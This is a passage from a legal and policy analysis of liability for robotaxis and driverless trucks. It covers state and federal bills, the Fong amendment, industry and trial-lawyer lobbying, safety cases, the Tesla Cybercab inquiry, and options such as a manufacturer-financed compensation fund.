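3. *What did lawmakers remove?* Taking away an existing right to sue is worse evidence against them than failing to create a new one.
4. *Who was not heard?* The people who stood to lose should have had a chance to object before the vote.

### State laws that look past the manufacturer

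Koopman accuses state lawmakers of shifting responsibility from manufacturers to owners, fleets or the computer. Texas's old and new definitions of the operator fit that description, and Oklahoma's apparently does too. California's law does not, because it places most duties on the manufacturer.

Such definitions benefit a developer mainly if it sells its system to someone else, because the buyer then receives the citations. Waymo gains much less, since it runs its own service. The definitions also did not take any claim away from crash victims. Several states have adopted much the same template, which suggests a common source. That source could be a company, but legislatures also copy one another. Koopman would need early drafts or correspondence to show where the template came from.

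Maryland's 2026 bills on driverless vehicles, SB 909 and HB 1295, raise the same complaint in another form. Daniel Hinkle is a lawyer for the American Association for Justice (AAJ), the trial lawyers' national lobby. Hinkle (2026), in *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, objected that the bills required only a plan for emergency crews and made no company legally responsible. The software developer, the vehicle maker and the fleet operator could therefore blame one another while the victim waited. He asked for four changes, all modeled on Virginia's SB 670:

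- a named certificate holder, legally responsible for the safe operation of each commercial vehicle;
- a ban on mandatory arbitration clauses, and on clauses that dictate which court hears a case;
- state approval before a company starts;
- power to revoke a company's whole authorization.

The last request is the most persuasive. Under the Maryland bills, the state would respond to a defect by suspending one vehicle's registration, while the same software would keep driving the rest of the fleet. Hinkle compared this to impounding a reckless driver's car and letting him drive another one the next day.

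Hinkle's first request may achieve less than he hopes. A judge could read "legally responsible for safe operation" as a duty owed to the state that has no bearing on damages, just as the old Texas definition covered only traffic compliance. If lawmakers want the certificate holder to pay crash victims, they should write that into the law. They should also check whether SB 670 became law, because Hinkle says in one place that Virginia's Senate passed it and in another that it was enacted.

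The Maryland bills are weak evidence of regulatory capture. They don't address liability, which suits companies, but Hinkle did not show that a company wrote them, they removed no existing right, and their opponents were able to testify.

### The campaign against arbitration clauses

Hinkle called arbitration a "rigged process" in which the company selects the arbitrator. That is unfair to Waymo, whose 2023 terms let the passenger help choose. His objections to arbitration's secrecy and lack of an appeal are stronger.

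A state ban would also face a legal obstacle in the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes most arbitration agreements enforceable. The Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected state rules that single out these agreements. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), it rejected a West Virginia rule against enforcing them in injury and death claims against nursing homes. A robotaxi company could rely on that decision in Maryland or Virginia. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims, so campaigners need a federal law, which they nearly got in 2018.

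### AV START

The AV START Act would have created the first federal framework for self-driving vehicles. Trial lawyers' two worries about it were arbitration and *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, which can block lawsuits as well as state regulations. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not sue Honda for selling a car without an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment.

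Before the bill collapsed, the trial lawyers had accepted its wording on both of those issues. According to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*, Senate committee staff released a new draft on a Monday late in 2018, after months of negotiation. The AAJ told lawmakers that the draft "adequately preserves the right to bring a claim under state law" and made forced arbitration less likely for people injured by a driverless vehicle and for the families of those killed. By Friday the group had read the whole bill and opposed it, saying that several new sections would harm consumers, passengers and other road users.

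Senator John Thune, a co-sponsor, said the lawyers' support was key to winning over most Democrats. The bill never passed, but other Democrats and their allies had also criticized it that week, so the AAJ was probably not the only reason it failed.

This episode is evidence against the idea that developers simply write their own rules. Staff rewrote a section to satisfy a group outside the industry, and that group could still help stop the bill. But the companies did not badly need the bill. Waymo and General Motors were going ahead with commercial services, and without a federal law the states kept setting the terms.

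### The Fong amendment

Ride-hailing companies made a much more direct attempt to limit their liability in 2026. Representative Vincent Fong, a California Republican, added an amendment to the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion, five-year road and transit funding bill. The amendment would protect companies such as Uber and Lyft from suits over crashes and assaults during rides, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (2026). It would also stop states from treating these companies as common carriers.

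Fong presents the Build America 250 Act as an update. Beecher Local's *Build America 250 Act would help Uber, Lyft with lawsuits* (2026) explains that the act builds on the Graves Amendment, an earlier federal law that shields car rental companies from vicarious liability for their customers' driving. Fong argues that courts in California, New York and Washington now make app companies pay for independent contractors' mistakes, which raises prices. Uber told Streetsblog USA that people sue it because it has high insurance coverage, even when nobody alleges that it was at fault.

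The comparison with car rental is weak because a rental company hands over the keys to a customer, while Uber recruits the driver, sends him to the passenger and takes a share of the fare. Lack of fault is also not a defense to a claim of vicarious liability.

People disagree about how far the protection goes. Tran and Luna (2026), a Democrat and a Republican in the House, told House leaders that a company would be immune even if it had ignored a warning from a background check or a complaint. Streetsblog USA reports exceptions for criminal activity and gross negligence. If those exceptions remain, a merely careless company would not be liable, but one that knowingly kept a dangerous driver might be.

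The four questions produce a fairly damning result:

- *Drafting.* Fong offered the text, and Uber and Lyft support it. Uber spent almost $1 million lobbying on the wider bill and Lyft about $250,000. None of this proves that they wrote the amendment.
- *Gains.* The companies would save money, and injured passengers would be left with a claim against a driver who may have little.
- *Removal.* The amendment would override the state law behind several of Uber's recent defeats, including the April 2026 ruling that it was a common carrier.
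- *Hearing.* The committee approved the amendment by 35 votes to 30, early in the morning of May 22, during a 15-hour session that produced 160 amendments. The main protests came afterward.

More than 1,800 people who say Uber drivers assaulted or abused them wrote to House leaders. In June the Democratic Women's Caucus (2026) led 128 members of Congress in asking the Speaker to remove the provision, and state lawmakers made the same request in a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026). Hoodline (2026), citing Roll Call, describes the committee vote as party-line, although Tran and Luna say the opposition was bipartisan. Fong's office replied that states could still require stricter background checks, but under the provision a passenger could no longer sue a company for ignoring the results.

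Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about federal car safety law in the 1960s, objected to the "midnight congressional vote". *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) reports that he thinks this vote and a California ballot initiative are dismantling sixty years of auto safety law just as autonomous vehicles arrive in large numbers. He challenged Uber to prove in court that its technology is safe.

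Nader has a good point about the timing of the vote, but the amendment may not cover robotaxis. The wording quoted by the Office of Rep. Derek Tran concerns harm from a vehicle used "by an app-based driver". If that means a human, Uber would be better protected when it sends a person than when it sends a Waymo. Uber might argue that the software is the driver, and Texas law makes that argument more plausible. Congress could prevent the dispute by defining the term. The ban on common-carrier status is a separate risk, because passengers who book a robotaxi through Uber might lose the higher duty of care that carriers owe.

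The amendment was not law in early December 2026. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* in July that the House would not take up the bill until after its August recess. Congress then extended existing transportation law through December 11, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). This pushed the debate into the session after the November elections, as Devitt (2026) had expected in *Senate spending patch would delay controversial OMB grant funding rule*. South Valley Ledger's *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11* (2026) reported that in late November supporters were still urging Congress to pass the bill. The House could still remove the amendment, so for now this is attempted capture at most.

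### The industry's case in the Senate

Robotaxi developers have asked Congress for something different. Jeff Farrah runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Lyft but not Tesla. He told the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4 that more than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024 and that human behavior was the most common factor in fatal crashes (Farrah 2026, *Hit the Road, Mac*). He said human drivers in San Francisco had 8.04 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, compared with 0.87 for Waymo.

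Twenty-six states have laws on deploying these vehicles, but Farrah argued that only the federal government can set uniform rules for how companies design and build them. He warned that without such rules, American companies risk losing to Chinese companies, which their government supports.

Some of his proposals would burden his own members. Developers would have to keep a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is acceptably safe) and report incidents to a national database. Other proposals would free them from existing limits. He wanted Congress to exempt vehicles built only for driverless use from rules about manual controls, and to let developers carry members of the public in test vehicles that don't meet federal standards.

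Farrah openly told senators that members of Congress had already put many of his association's priorities into bills, including the SELF DRIVE Act, so the industry has supplied part of the text. But the association published its proposals in January 2025, a year before the hearing, so opponents had time to read them. Farrah did not ask for immunity from lawsuits, and he wanted federal regulators to keep their powers to investigate and order recalls. Judged by the four questions, this looks like ordinary lobbying, and much more respectable than the Fong amendment.

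His proposed database would leave out crashes below a minimum level of damage and would have "strict confidential business information protections". Tesla used that kind of protection to black out the accounts of all its early robotaxi crashes. Victims might therefore lose some of the evidence they need to win a lawsuit, even if they keep every right to sue.

Detailed federal standards for how an automated driving system must perform could also protect developers through preemption. A developer could argue that a jury may not call a compliant system defective. Honda won with a similar argument about airbags, even though under existing federal law, meeting a safety standard does not by itself excuse a company from liability. A new statute could expressly preserve injured people's state-law claims. Farrah did not propose a rule on who pays after a crash, which suits companies that benefit from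 the present rule.

Industry influence can also be harder to see than testimony at a public hearing. 404 Media published a report that technology companies had special access before California's governor vetoed a safety bill for driverless trucks. The governor's office did not answer questions about lobbying. *Uber passed an insurance law in California* (Sumagaysay, 2026) describes a lawmaker's complaint that Uber left out key facts while lawmakers were considering an insurance law. Uber denies misleading anyone. Neither case concerns robotaxis, but a regulator looking at a robotaxi bill should also ask who met the decision-makers privately and what those people left out.

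### Are trial lawyers any different?

In July 2026 several commentators accused trial lawyers, rather than the robotaxi industry, of trying to shape the rules to their own advantage. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Alex Tabarrok, an economist, argued in Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the AAJ, a trial lawyers' association, had lobbied against these vehicles for nearly a decade. He cited data from 220 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. He wrote that lawyers earn a huge amount from ordinary car accidents and want to keep the right to sue manufacturers.

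Injury lawyers have a financial interest in the rules. They usually take a share of what their clients win, so they gain from large awards and lose if crashes become rare. Their lobby took up the issue early, as the American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) shows. It helped shape the text of the AV START bill, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that one of the lobby's demands was again an obstacle to agreement in the Senate.

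If the lawyers have delayed safer cars, the harm could be considerable. By Farrah's San Francisco figures, robotaxis avoid about seven injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of humans. A delay that kept them from replacing ten million miles of human driving would therefore lead to about 70 more injury crashes. The true figure is probably lower, because these are the industry's numbers and some robotaxi trips replace walking or a bus ride.

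It is much less clear that the lawyers caused such a delay. Waymo expanded to 15 cities without the federal law that the AAJ helped to stop. Hinkle said that he objected only to deploying the technology in Maryland without accountability, although opposing a bill can slow deployment whatever the motive. Reason's *The people fighting technology that could save thousands of lives* (2026) repeats Tabarrok's charge but undermines Carney's. It cites a count by the policy analyst Brian Chau, in which labor unions made up 78% of the groups opposing autonomous vehicles and spent close to 70% of the money. Chau admits that his measures are imperfect, but on his figures the lawyers are not the main opponents.

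The lobbies differ most in what they want lawmakers to remove. The Fong amendment would take away claims that injured people have now. The lawyers mostly want to preserve such claims, and their proposed ban on arbitration clauses would remove a contract term that companies impose on passengers. The lawyers' requests are therefore easier to defend, though this doesn't show that they are disinterested. Tabarrok would have an insurer pay victims directly, as in Britain, so most would not have to sue a manufacturer. The AAJ's response to such a proposal would reveal more about its motives than its opposition to arbitration does.

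In California, Uber and trial lawyers ended up bargaining with each other. Uber backed a ballot initiative to cap lawyers' fees and limit damages in all car crashes, including those with no ride-hailing vehicle, and spent $42 million on advertisements attacking injury lawyers. The initiative did not mention robotaxi companies, but limits that broad would also have reduced what they owed. The Consumer Attorneys of California responded with an initiative to make ride-hailing companies liable for their drivers' misconduct.

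Both initiatives qualified for the November ballot on June 17, 2026, but the two sides agreed to withdraw them the next day, so Californians never voted on whether Uber should be liable for its drivers' actions. Uber promised better safety measures, and the lawyers accepted a cap on medical claims. Consumer Watchdog (2026) called the compromise reasonable, although its president, Jamie Court, suspected that Uber had launched its initiative to make the lawyers drop theirs.

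## Judging what a safety case adds

The robotaxi industry's proposals to Congress would require developers to keep a *safety case*, a written argument that their system is acceptably safe. This requirement would apply before anyone gets hurt, so it could prevent injuries that a lawsuit can only compensate. It could also give a company an impressive document to show a jury. Its value depends largely on who checks the safety case and what legal effect the document has.

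### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a *claim* that could turn out to be false. *Evidence*, such as test results, supports the claim, and an *argument* explains why that evidence is enough. After a disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, Britain introduced a requirement for offshore platforms to have safety cases, which has been in force since the 1990s.

A developer might claim that its robotaxis do not illegally pass stopped school buses. It might argue that a car would do so only if it failed to recognize the bus, wrongly decided to go, or followed bad advice, and that the company would catch any remaining failures. Each part of the argument needs its own claim and evidence.

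| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes the bus, its flashing lights and its stop arms in time to brake | Tests with real buses at dawn, in rain and from different angles | A car detects the lights too late |
| It stays stopped until the arms fold in | Track tests, simulations and records from public roads | A car stops, then pulls away too early |
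| A remote assistant's wrong answer cannot make it go | Trials in which staff deliberately give wrong answers | A car obeys a wrong answer |
| The company notices failures and fixes them, or withdraws the cars | Vehicle logs, complaints from schools, and a limit on failures | Failures continue after a fix |

Waymo could not have supported the last two claims. One of its cars passed a school bus in Austin because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and other cars kept passing school buses after the software update meant to stop them. A safety case that covered only the software would have missed the remote agent.

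The evidence can take a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that its cars illegally pass fewer than one bus in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of that many encounters without a failure would be about 5%. A software update weakens the evidence because the earlier encounters tested a different version. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and must argue that their simulated buses are realistic enough.

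The best-known American standard for these documents is UL 4600, which is voluntary. The standards body UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman helped to write it. It lists topics that a developer must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance, but sets no pass mark such as a maximum crash rate. It also requires an assessor who is independent of the development team, and measurements called *safety performance indicators*, each with a limit tied to a claim. If the cars pass more buses than the limit allows, the claim is false and the company has to deal with it.

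Waymo described its method in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a term from automotive engineering. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software design, in how it drives, and in the daily running of the service. It updates the safety case as these change, and separately reviews whether the arguments and evidence are credible. The paper explains the method but doesn't include the full safety case, so readers can't use it to check Waymo's conclusions about its cars.

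### Proof before deployment or damages afterward

A duty to prove safety in advance is most valuable where nobody can sue. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child endangers children but causes no injury to compensate. A safety case with a limit on such failures would still require the company to act.

The economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Rules work better when the party that causes harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and they also save administrative costs, which arise only after harm occurs. Both sets of conditions apply to robotaxis. Alphabet can pay almost any award, but a start-up might go bankrupt after one bad crash, and any company may escape a claim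 too small to justify hiring an expert. Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do. A safety case narrows that gap because the developer has to write down what it knows.

Critics reply that the company writes the argument, chooses the evidence and judges the result. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a driving system has a strong reason to make the same assumption. It could then use its safety case to persuade legislators to lift restrictions and jurors to excuse a crash.

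The critics' worry is justified if nobody outside the company can reject a weak safety case, or if having a safety case defeats a victim's claim. A bill in Congress would do little to solve the first problem but would mostly avoid the second.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Representative Bob Latta introduced it on February 5, 2026. The latest text appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), which Representative Gus Bilirakis offered a few days later.

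The bill is not law. Bilirakis's subcommittee approved it on February 10 by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Farrah, the industry's lobbyist, praised its "clear rules", while Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "deeply flawed legislation". The full committee had reached no bipartisan agreement by June and appears not to have approved the bill by early December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again.

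Under the substitute, nobody could sell or introduce an ADS without a safety case. The document would have to cover:

- the system's hardware and software, including its backups;
- the conditions in which it is designed to drive, and how it drives in them;
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods behind it;
- its safety performance, and the criteria the company used to judge that performance;
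- how it anticipates and responds to possible crashes;
- how it meets a list of *competencies*, such as obeying traffic law, coming to a safe stop, and detecting and responding to school buses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as Latta introduced it, required the company to argue, as its overall claim, that its system posed no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. The substitute requires it to argue instead that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". The two claims are similar because existing federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk. Neither version specifies how much risk is unreasonable or requires the system to drive as well as a human.

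The substitute also lists optional subjects for a safety case, including how the company checks software changes before release, monitors its cars in service and learns from near misses. These should be compulsory, because monitoring cars in service should catch failures like Waymo's with school buses. UL 4600 requires monitoring and an independent assessment, but the bill requires neither.

NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of a system. A developer would certify that it had completed the safety case and would not need anyone's approval. It would give the document to NHTSA only on request and would not have to publish it.

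In return, once a developer had a safety case with the required contents, no state could prohibit it "in whole or in part" from making or selling the system, or from introducing it into interstate commerce. States would keep control of traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. They could no longer demand their own reports of serious crashes, but would have access to a federal database.

It is unclear whether a state could still restrict a robotaxi service. Sidley, discussing an earlier draft, expected the bill to override much existing state regulation. But the firm noted that the wording concerns making, selling and introducing vehicles, so states might still be able to revoke an operating license.

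California's freeway ban on Waymo would be a good test. The ban might survive, because Waymo does not sell its cars and the DMV restricted where cars already in service could go. But the substitute protects a state's authority over how vehicles operate only where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the ADS. The DMV acted because of how the ADS had performed, so Waymo could argue that the ban is not protected. Waymo would still have to show that the ban amounted to a prohibition on introducing its vehicles.

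Injured people would keep their ordinary claims, because complying with the safety-case duty would "not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law behind most negligence and product claims. But that wording might not protect every claim. Existing vehicle safety law contains a very similar clause, and Honda still won the airbag case. In 2011, however, the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue Mazda over a type of seat belt that federal rules permitted, because letting carmakers choose the type was not an important federal goal.

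Requiring a company to write a safety case does not mean endorsing any particular design, so a robotaxi claim looks more like the Mazda case, at least until NHTSA issues detailed driving standards.

### Can "appropriately" be an objective standard?

Existing law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". A braking standard, for example, can set the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed, so two engineers testing the same car should get the same result.

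The SELF DRIVE Act's competencies are much vaguer. An ADS must "detect and respond appropriately" to cyclists and pedestrians who are "likely to be present". Suppose a robotaxi slows to 15 mph and passes a wobbling cyclist with three feet to spare. The developer may consider that appropriate, while an NHTSA engineer thinks the car should have waited. Sidley points out that reasonable manufacturers and regulators may disagree about what such words mean, and that courts have strictly enforced the requirement that standards be objective.

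If NHTSA rejected a safety case over the cyclist, the developer could argue in court that it had broken no objective rule. NHTSA's legal position would be stronger if a required section were missing. It might therefore find it easier to penalize an incomplete document than a bad argument, which would defeat much of the purpose of requiring a safety case. The substitute would allow, but not require, the agency to issue standards that define the competencies more precisely.

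NHTSA has started work on a more testable approach. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would seek comments on "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and on tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and he hopes to finish the work before President Trump's term ends.

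Published tests suit school bus stops because when a bus puts out its stop arm, the car either stays stopped or drives on. A pass mark for merging into heavy traffic is harder to write, and a developer could tune its system to the published tests. A safety case would still be useful for situations that no test covers.

### Tesla's Cybercab and the limits of self-certification

American carmakers already certify their own vehicles. NHTSA checks some designs afterward but approves none in advance. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every federal standard that applies to it. On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began offering rides in the car, the agency opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining how far Tesla's certification relied on the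 company's own decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

The brake standard is the most awkward for Tesla because it requires that a "foot control" activate the brakes, and the Cybercab has none (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla will likely argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car that drives itself (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

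Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also has a car without a steering wheel, but it asked NHTSA for an exemption and received approval in July for a limited commercial service. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, describes the contrast but adds that self-certification is the normal route, not a shortcut Tesla invented. Self-certification also helps Tesla commercially, because it doesn't limit the number of vehicles, while the main exemption for commercial use covers at most 2,500 a year.

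On September 10 NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Tesla received an extension to October 30, and Rivers reports that its public response was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA appears not to have announced a finding by early December, and Tesla kept adding Cybercabs to its Texas fleet in the meantime.

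The inquiry shows that self-certification has some force, since NHTSA acted on the first day and can demand sworn answers. But Tesla itself decided which standards applied, NHTSA began its inquiry only after the service had started, and passengers still cannot read Tesla's reasons. A safety case under the SELF DRIVE Act would have much the same weaknesses, but it would have to exist before the launch, so NHTSA could ask for a finished argument instead of drafting 21 requests to reconstruct one.

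A missing pedal does not by itself show that the Cybercab is dangerous. NHTSA has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive, and it began eight rulemakings within a year to update its standards. The existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act would go further by barring federal standards from requiring controls meant only for a human driver, as long as a passenger could order the car to stop safely and then get out.

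Tesla's certificate does not address how the car drives. In October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The notice lists three links to video footage as evidence, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. Even if the allegation were true, the Cybercab could meet every standard for brakes, lights and mirrors.

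### A stricter bill for trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act, the road funding bill that contains the Fong amendment, also requires safety cases for some commercial vehicles. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the requirement applies to those that weigh at least 10,001 pounds, carry large numbers of passengers or transport hazardous materials, which leaves out most robotaxis.

| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
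|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | All vehicles with an ADS, including robotaxis | Trucks and other large commercial vehicles |
| What the company must argue | The system meets the need for motor vehicle safety | The system is at least as safe as a human-driven commercial vehicle |
| Outside approval | None | None |
| Driver's duties | Not assigned | Normally assigned to the manufacturer at Levels 4 and 5 |
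| Remote staff | No specific rules | Commercial license required, and location in the United States |
| State law | No bans on making or selling a system that has a safety case | Federal officials can override some state rules case by case |

The provision that matters most for liability would normally require the manufacturer of a driverless truck to "assume and observe" a human driver's duties in operating the vehicle in real time. Sidley concludes that this would make the manufacturer the driver for liability purposes. That seems right, because the provision also preserves strict liability and existing common-law defenses, which would be odd if it concerned only traffic rules. A cyclist hit by a driverless truck could then ask whether a careful driver would have stopped, much as Widen and Koopman propose. Neither bill would give the same help to a cyclist hit by a robotaxi.

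The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved BUILD America 250 by 62 votes to 2 in May. The full House had not passed the bill when Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) described it in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, despite that title. It was still not law in early December. After Democrats won the House in November, campaigners urged them to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee next year, said he would not start from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The provisions on trucks may therefore reappear in 2027 even if this bill expires.

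### Using a safety case in court

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus, pulls away while the stop arm is still out and hits a child. Lawyers for both the family and the company would want to use the safety case.

The company would present the safety case as a defense. If its engineers had foreseen the danger, tested for it and set a sensible limit on failures, that would be good evidence of reasonable care. A federal safety-case standard could protect the company further in some states, which is the strongest reason to worry that safety cases will help companies avoid liability. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design risk if the product met a mandatory federal standard that governed that risk. The family could overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the company had withheld relevant information from the government.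 The SELF DRIVE Act's clause on common-law claims might not remove the presumption, because it comes from state law and does not exempt anyone outright.

The family could use the same document to prove that the company knew of the risk. A hazard analysis might list "car moves before stop arm folds in" and record a decision to postpone the fix. That would help show negligence and perhaps justify punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a burning Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and cheap fixes were available.

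An honest safety case can unfairly count against the company that wrote it, because it lists many dangers that a careless company may never have written down. Jurors should pay more attention to what the company did about a known risk than to the fact that it knew, because otherwise companies will learn to write vaguer documents.

The family could also argue that the company failed to meet the standard in its own safety case. For example, the company might have promised to suspend service near schools after two failures in a month, then recorded five and kept operating there. Courts usually let jurors consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what care required, but don't treat those rules as binding. This protects a company that sets itself a higher standard than the law does. If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, having no safety case would break federal law, but the family would still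 have to show that a proper one would have prevented the crash.

A safety case is also unlikely to help a victim whose claim is too small to pay for a safety engineer to read and interpret it.

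## Choosing a liability rule for driverless fleets

The cyclist whose leg a robotaxi broke at a red light has lost $200,000, and a safety case will not pay him. A legislator who wants to settle how he gets paid has at least four options:

- Leave it to the courts.
- Require a company to accept full liability before it gets a permit.
- Pay victims from a fund that manufacturers finance.
- Free a manufacturer from most design-defect claims once its fleet is at least twice as safe as human drivers.

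A state permit authority could impose only the permit condition, and it may need new legislation even for that. The fund would require an act of Congress, and the twice-as-safe rule would work best as a federal regulation.

### Leaving it to the courts

American states now mostly require an injured cyclist to prove negligence or a defect, largely by default, and the parties the jury finds responsible pay. Large claims give a company a strong reason to be careful, but small claims give it much less reason because they are rarely worth bringing.

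Buchanan and Myers thought in 2023 that any replacement was a long way off. They cite a RAND survey of carmakers, start-ups, insurers and government officials. No industry expert in the survey thought a national no-fault system was likely to succeed, and only 23% thought a state one was. Most respondents believed existing insurance would adapt.

In *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, the actuaries Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023) expect insurers to judge a robotaxi's driving much as they judge a person's, by asking whether it obeyed the rules of the road and drove prudently. They treat expensive product liability claims as a rare extreme. If insurers settle on that basis, the cyclist gets most of what Widen and Koopman's computer driver rule would give him, without a statute. But a company that chooses to go to court can still insist that he prove a defect.

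### Full liability as a permit condition

Changing Lanes proposed in 2026 that states refuse a permit to any company that will not accept "100 percent of liability" for incidents that occur while its system is in control. The company could later recover money from a supplier, but the injured person would deal with one defendant. Because the duty would come from the permit, the company could not escape it through its customer terms.

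According to the newsletter, no known jurisdiction had adopted this rule. It suggested that the Texas DMV could add the condition without new legislation, but Texas began issuing permits without the condition. The closest existing laws are Germany's strict liability for a vehicle's keeper and Britain's statute requiring the insurer to pay first.

The proposal does not settle what the cyclist must prove. "Accepting liability" could mean paying only when the car drove badly, or paying for every injury in a crash that involved the car. In the Phoenix crash, where another car hit a stopped Waymo at high speed, Waymo would owe nothing under the first reading but would pay everyone who was hurt, perhaps including the other driver, under the second. A legislator who copied the newsletter's wording would leave that choice to the courts.

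### A fund that manufacturers finance

Abraham and Rabin worked out their federal fund in much more detail in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They compare it to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not the employer was careless. A victim would have to show only that the injury arose out of the operation of a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle. According to Buchanan and Myers, the manufacturers' assessments would eventually depend on how often their vehicles crash.

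The fund would pay:

- medical costs without limit, apart from small copayments;
- up to $1 million in lost wages;
- up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries;
- up to $1 million to the heirs of a person who dies.

In exchange, victims could no longer sue the manufacturer for bodily injury, except for punitive damages where state law allows them. They could still sue third parties, such as a hacker or a careless road agency.

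Under this approach, if $120,000 of the cyclist's loss is medical bills and lost wages and his leg heals fully, he would collect roughly that amount quickly, but nothing for pain. Someone with injuries like Dillon Angulo's, which the *Benavides* jury valued at $70 million, could give up far more.

Abraham and Rabin argue that the fund would improve incentives because manufacturers would pay even for crashes that nobody yet knows how to avoid. Suppose two driverless cars exchange radio warnings, and they crash because one car's radio fails. The other car's maker would still pay for injuries to that car's passengers, so it would have a reason to develop a backup.

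The fund would start only when about a quarter of registered vehicles are at Level 4 or 5. The United States has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, so the threshold would be about 70 million driverless ones, compared with Waymo's few thousand. Ordinary law would continue to apply until then, so the plan offers little to a legislator regulating today's fleets.

### Liability that depends on the fleet's record

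Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should judge a driverless system's design by the fleet's overall record, because a single system drives the whole fleet. The manufacturer would not be liable for crashes in which the system functioned properly if testing before launch showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and the manufacturer warned consumers of the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the cost of insuring the vehicle. It would still be liable for broken hardware and programming errors, among other things.

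The red-light cyclist would then have to argue that the system malfunctioned. The company would reply that the system worked properly and that its design was safe on average. If the company won, he would have to rely on his own insurance or bear the loss. The warning would not help him, since he had not bought anything.

Abraham and Rabin consider Geistfeld's standard too easy to meet. Forecasters expected automation to cut crashes by 80% or 90%, so most manufacturers would meet it, and one that could cheaply do better would have less reason to try. They add that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld meant his standard only for the transition to driverless cars and expected a different comparison to replace it.

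For deaths, though, the standard may be too hard to test. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its own rate was less than half of that. Injuries are much more common, so at the human injury-crash rate the industry reports for San Francisco, less than a million miles without an injury crash would be enough. Testing before launch could therefore show that a car was twice as safe for injuries but provide almost no evidence about deaths.

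| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Effect on the company | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
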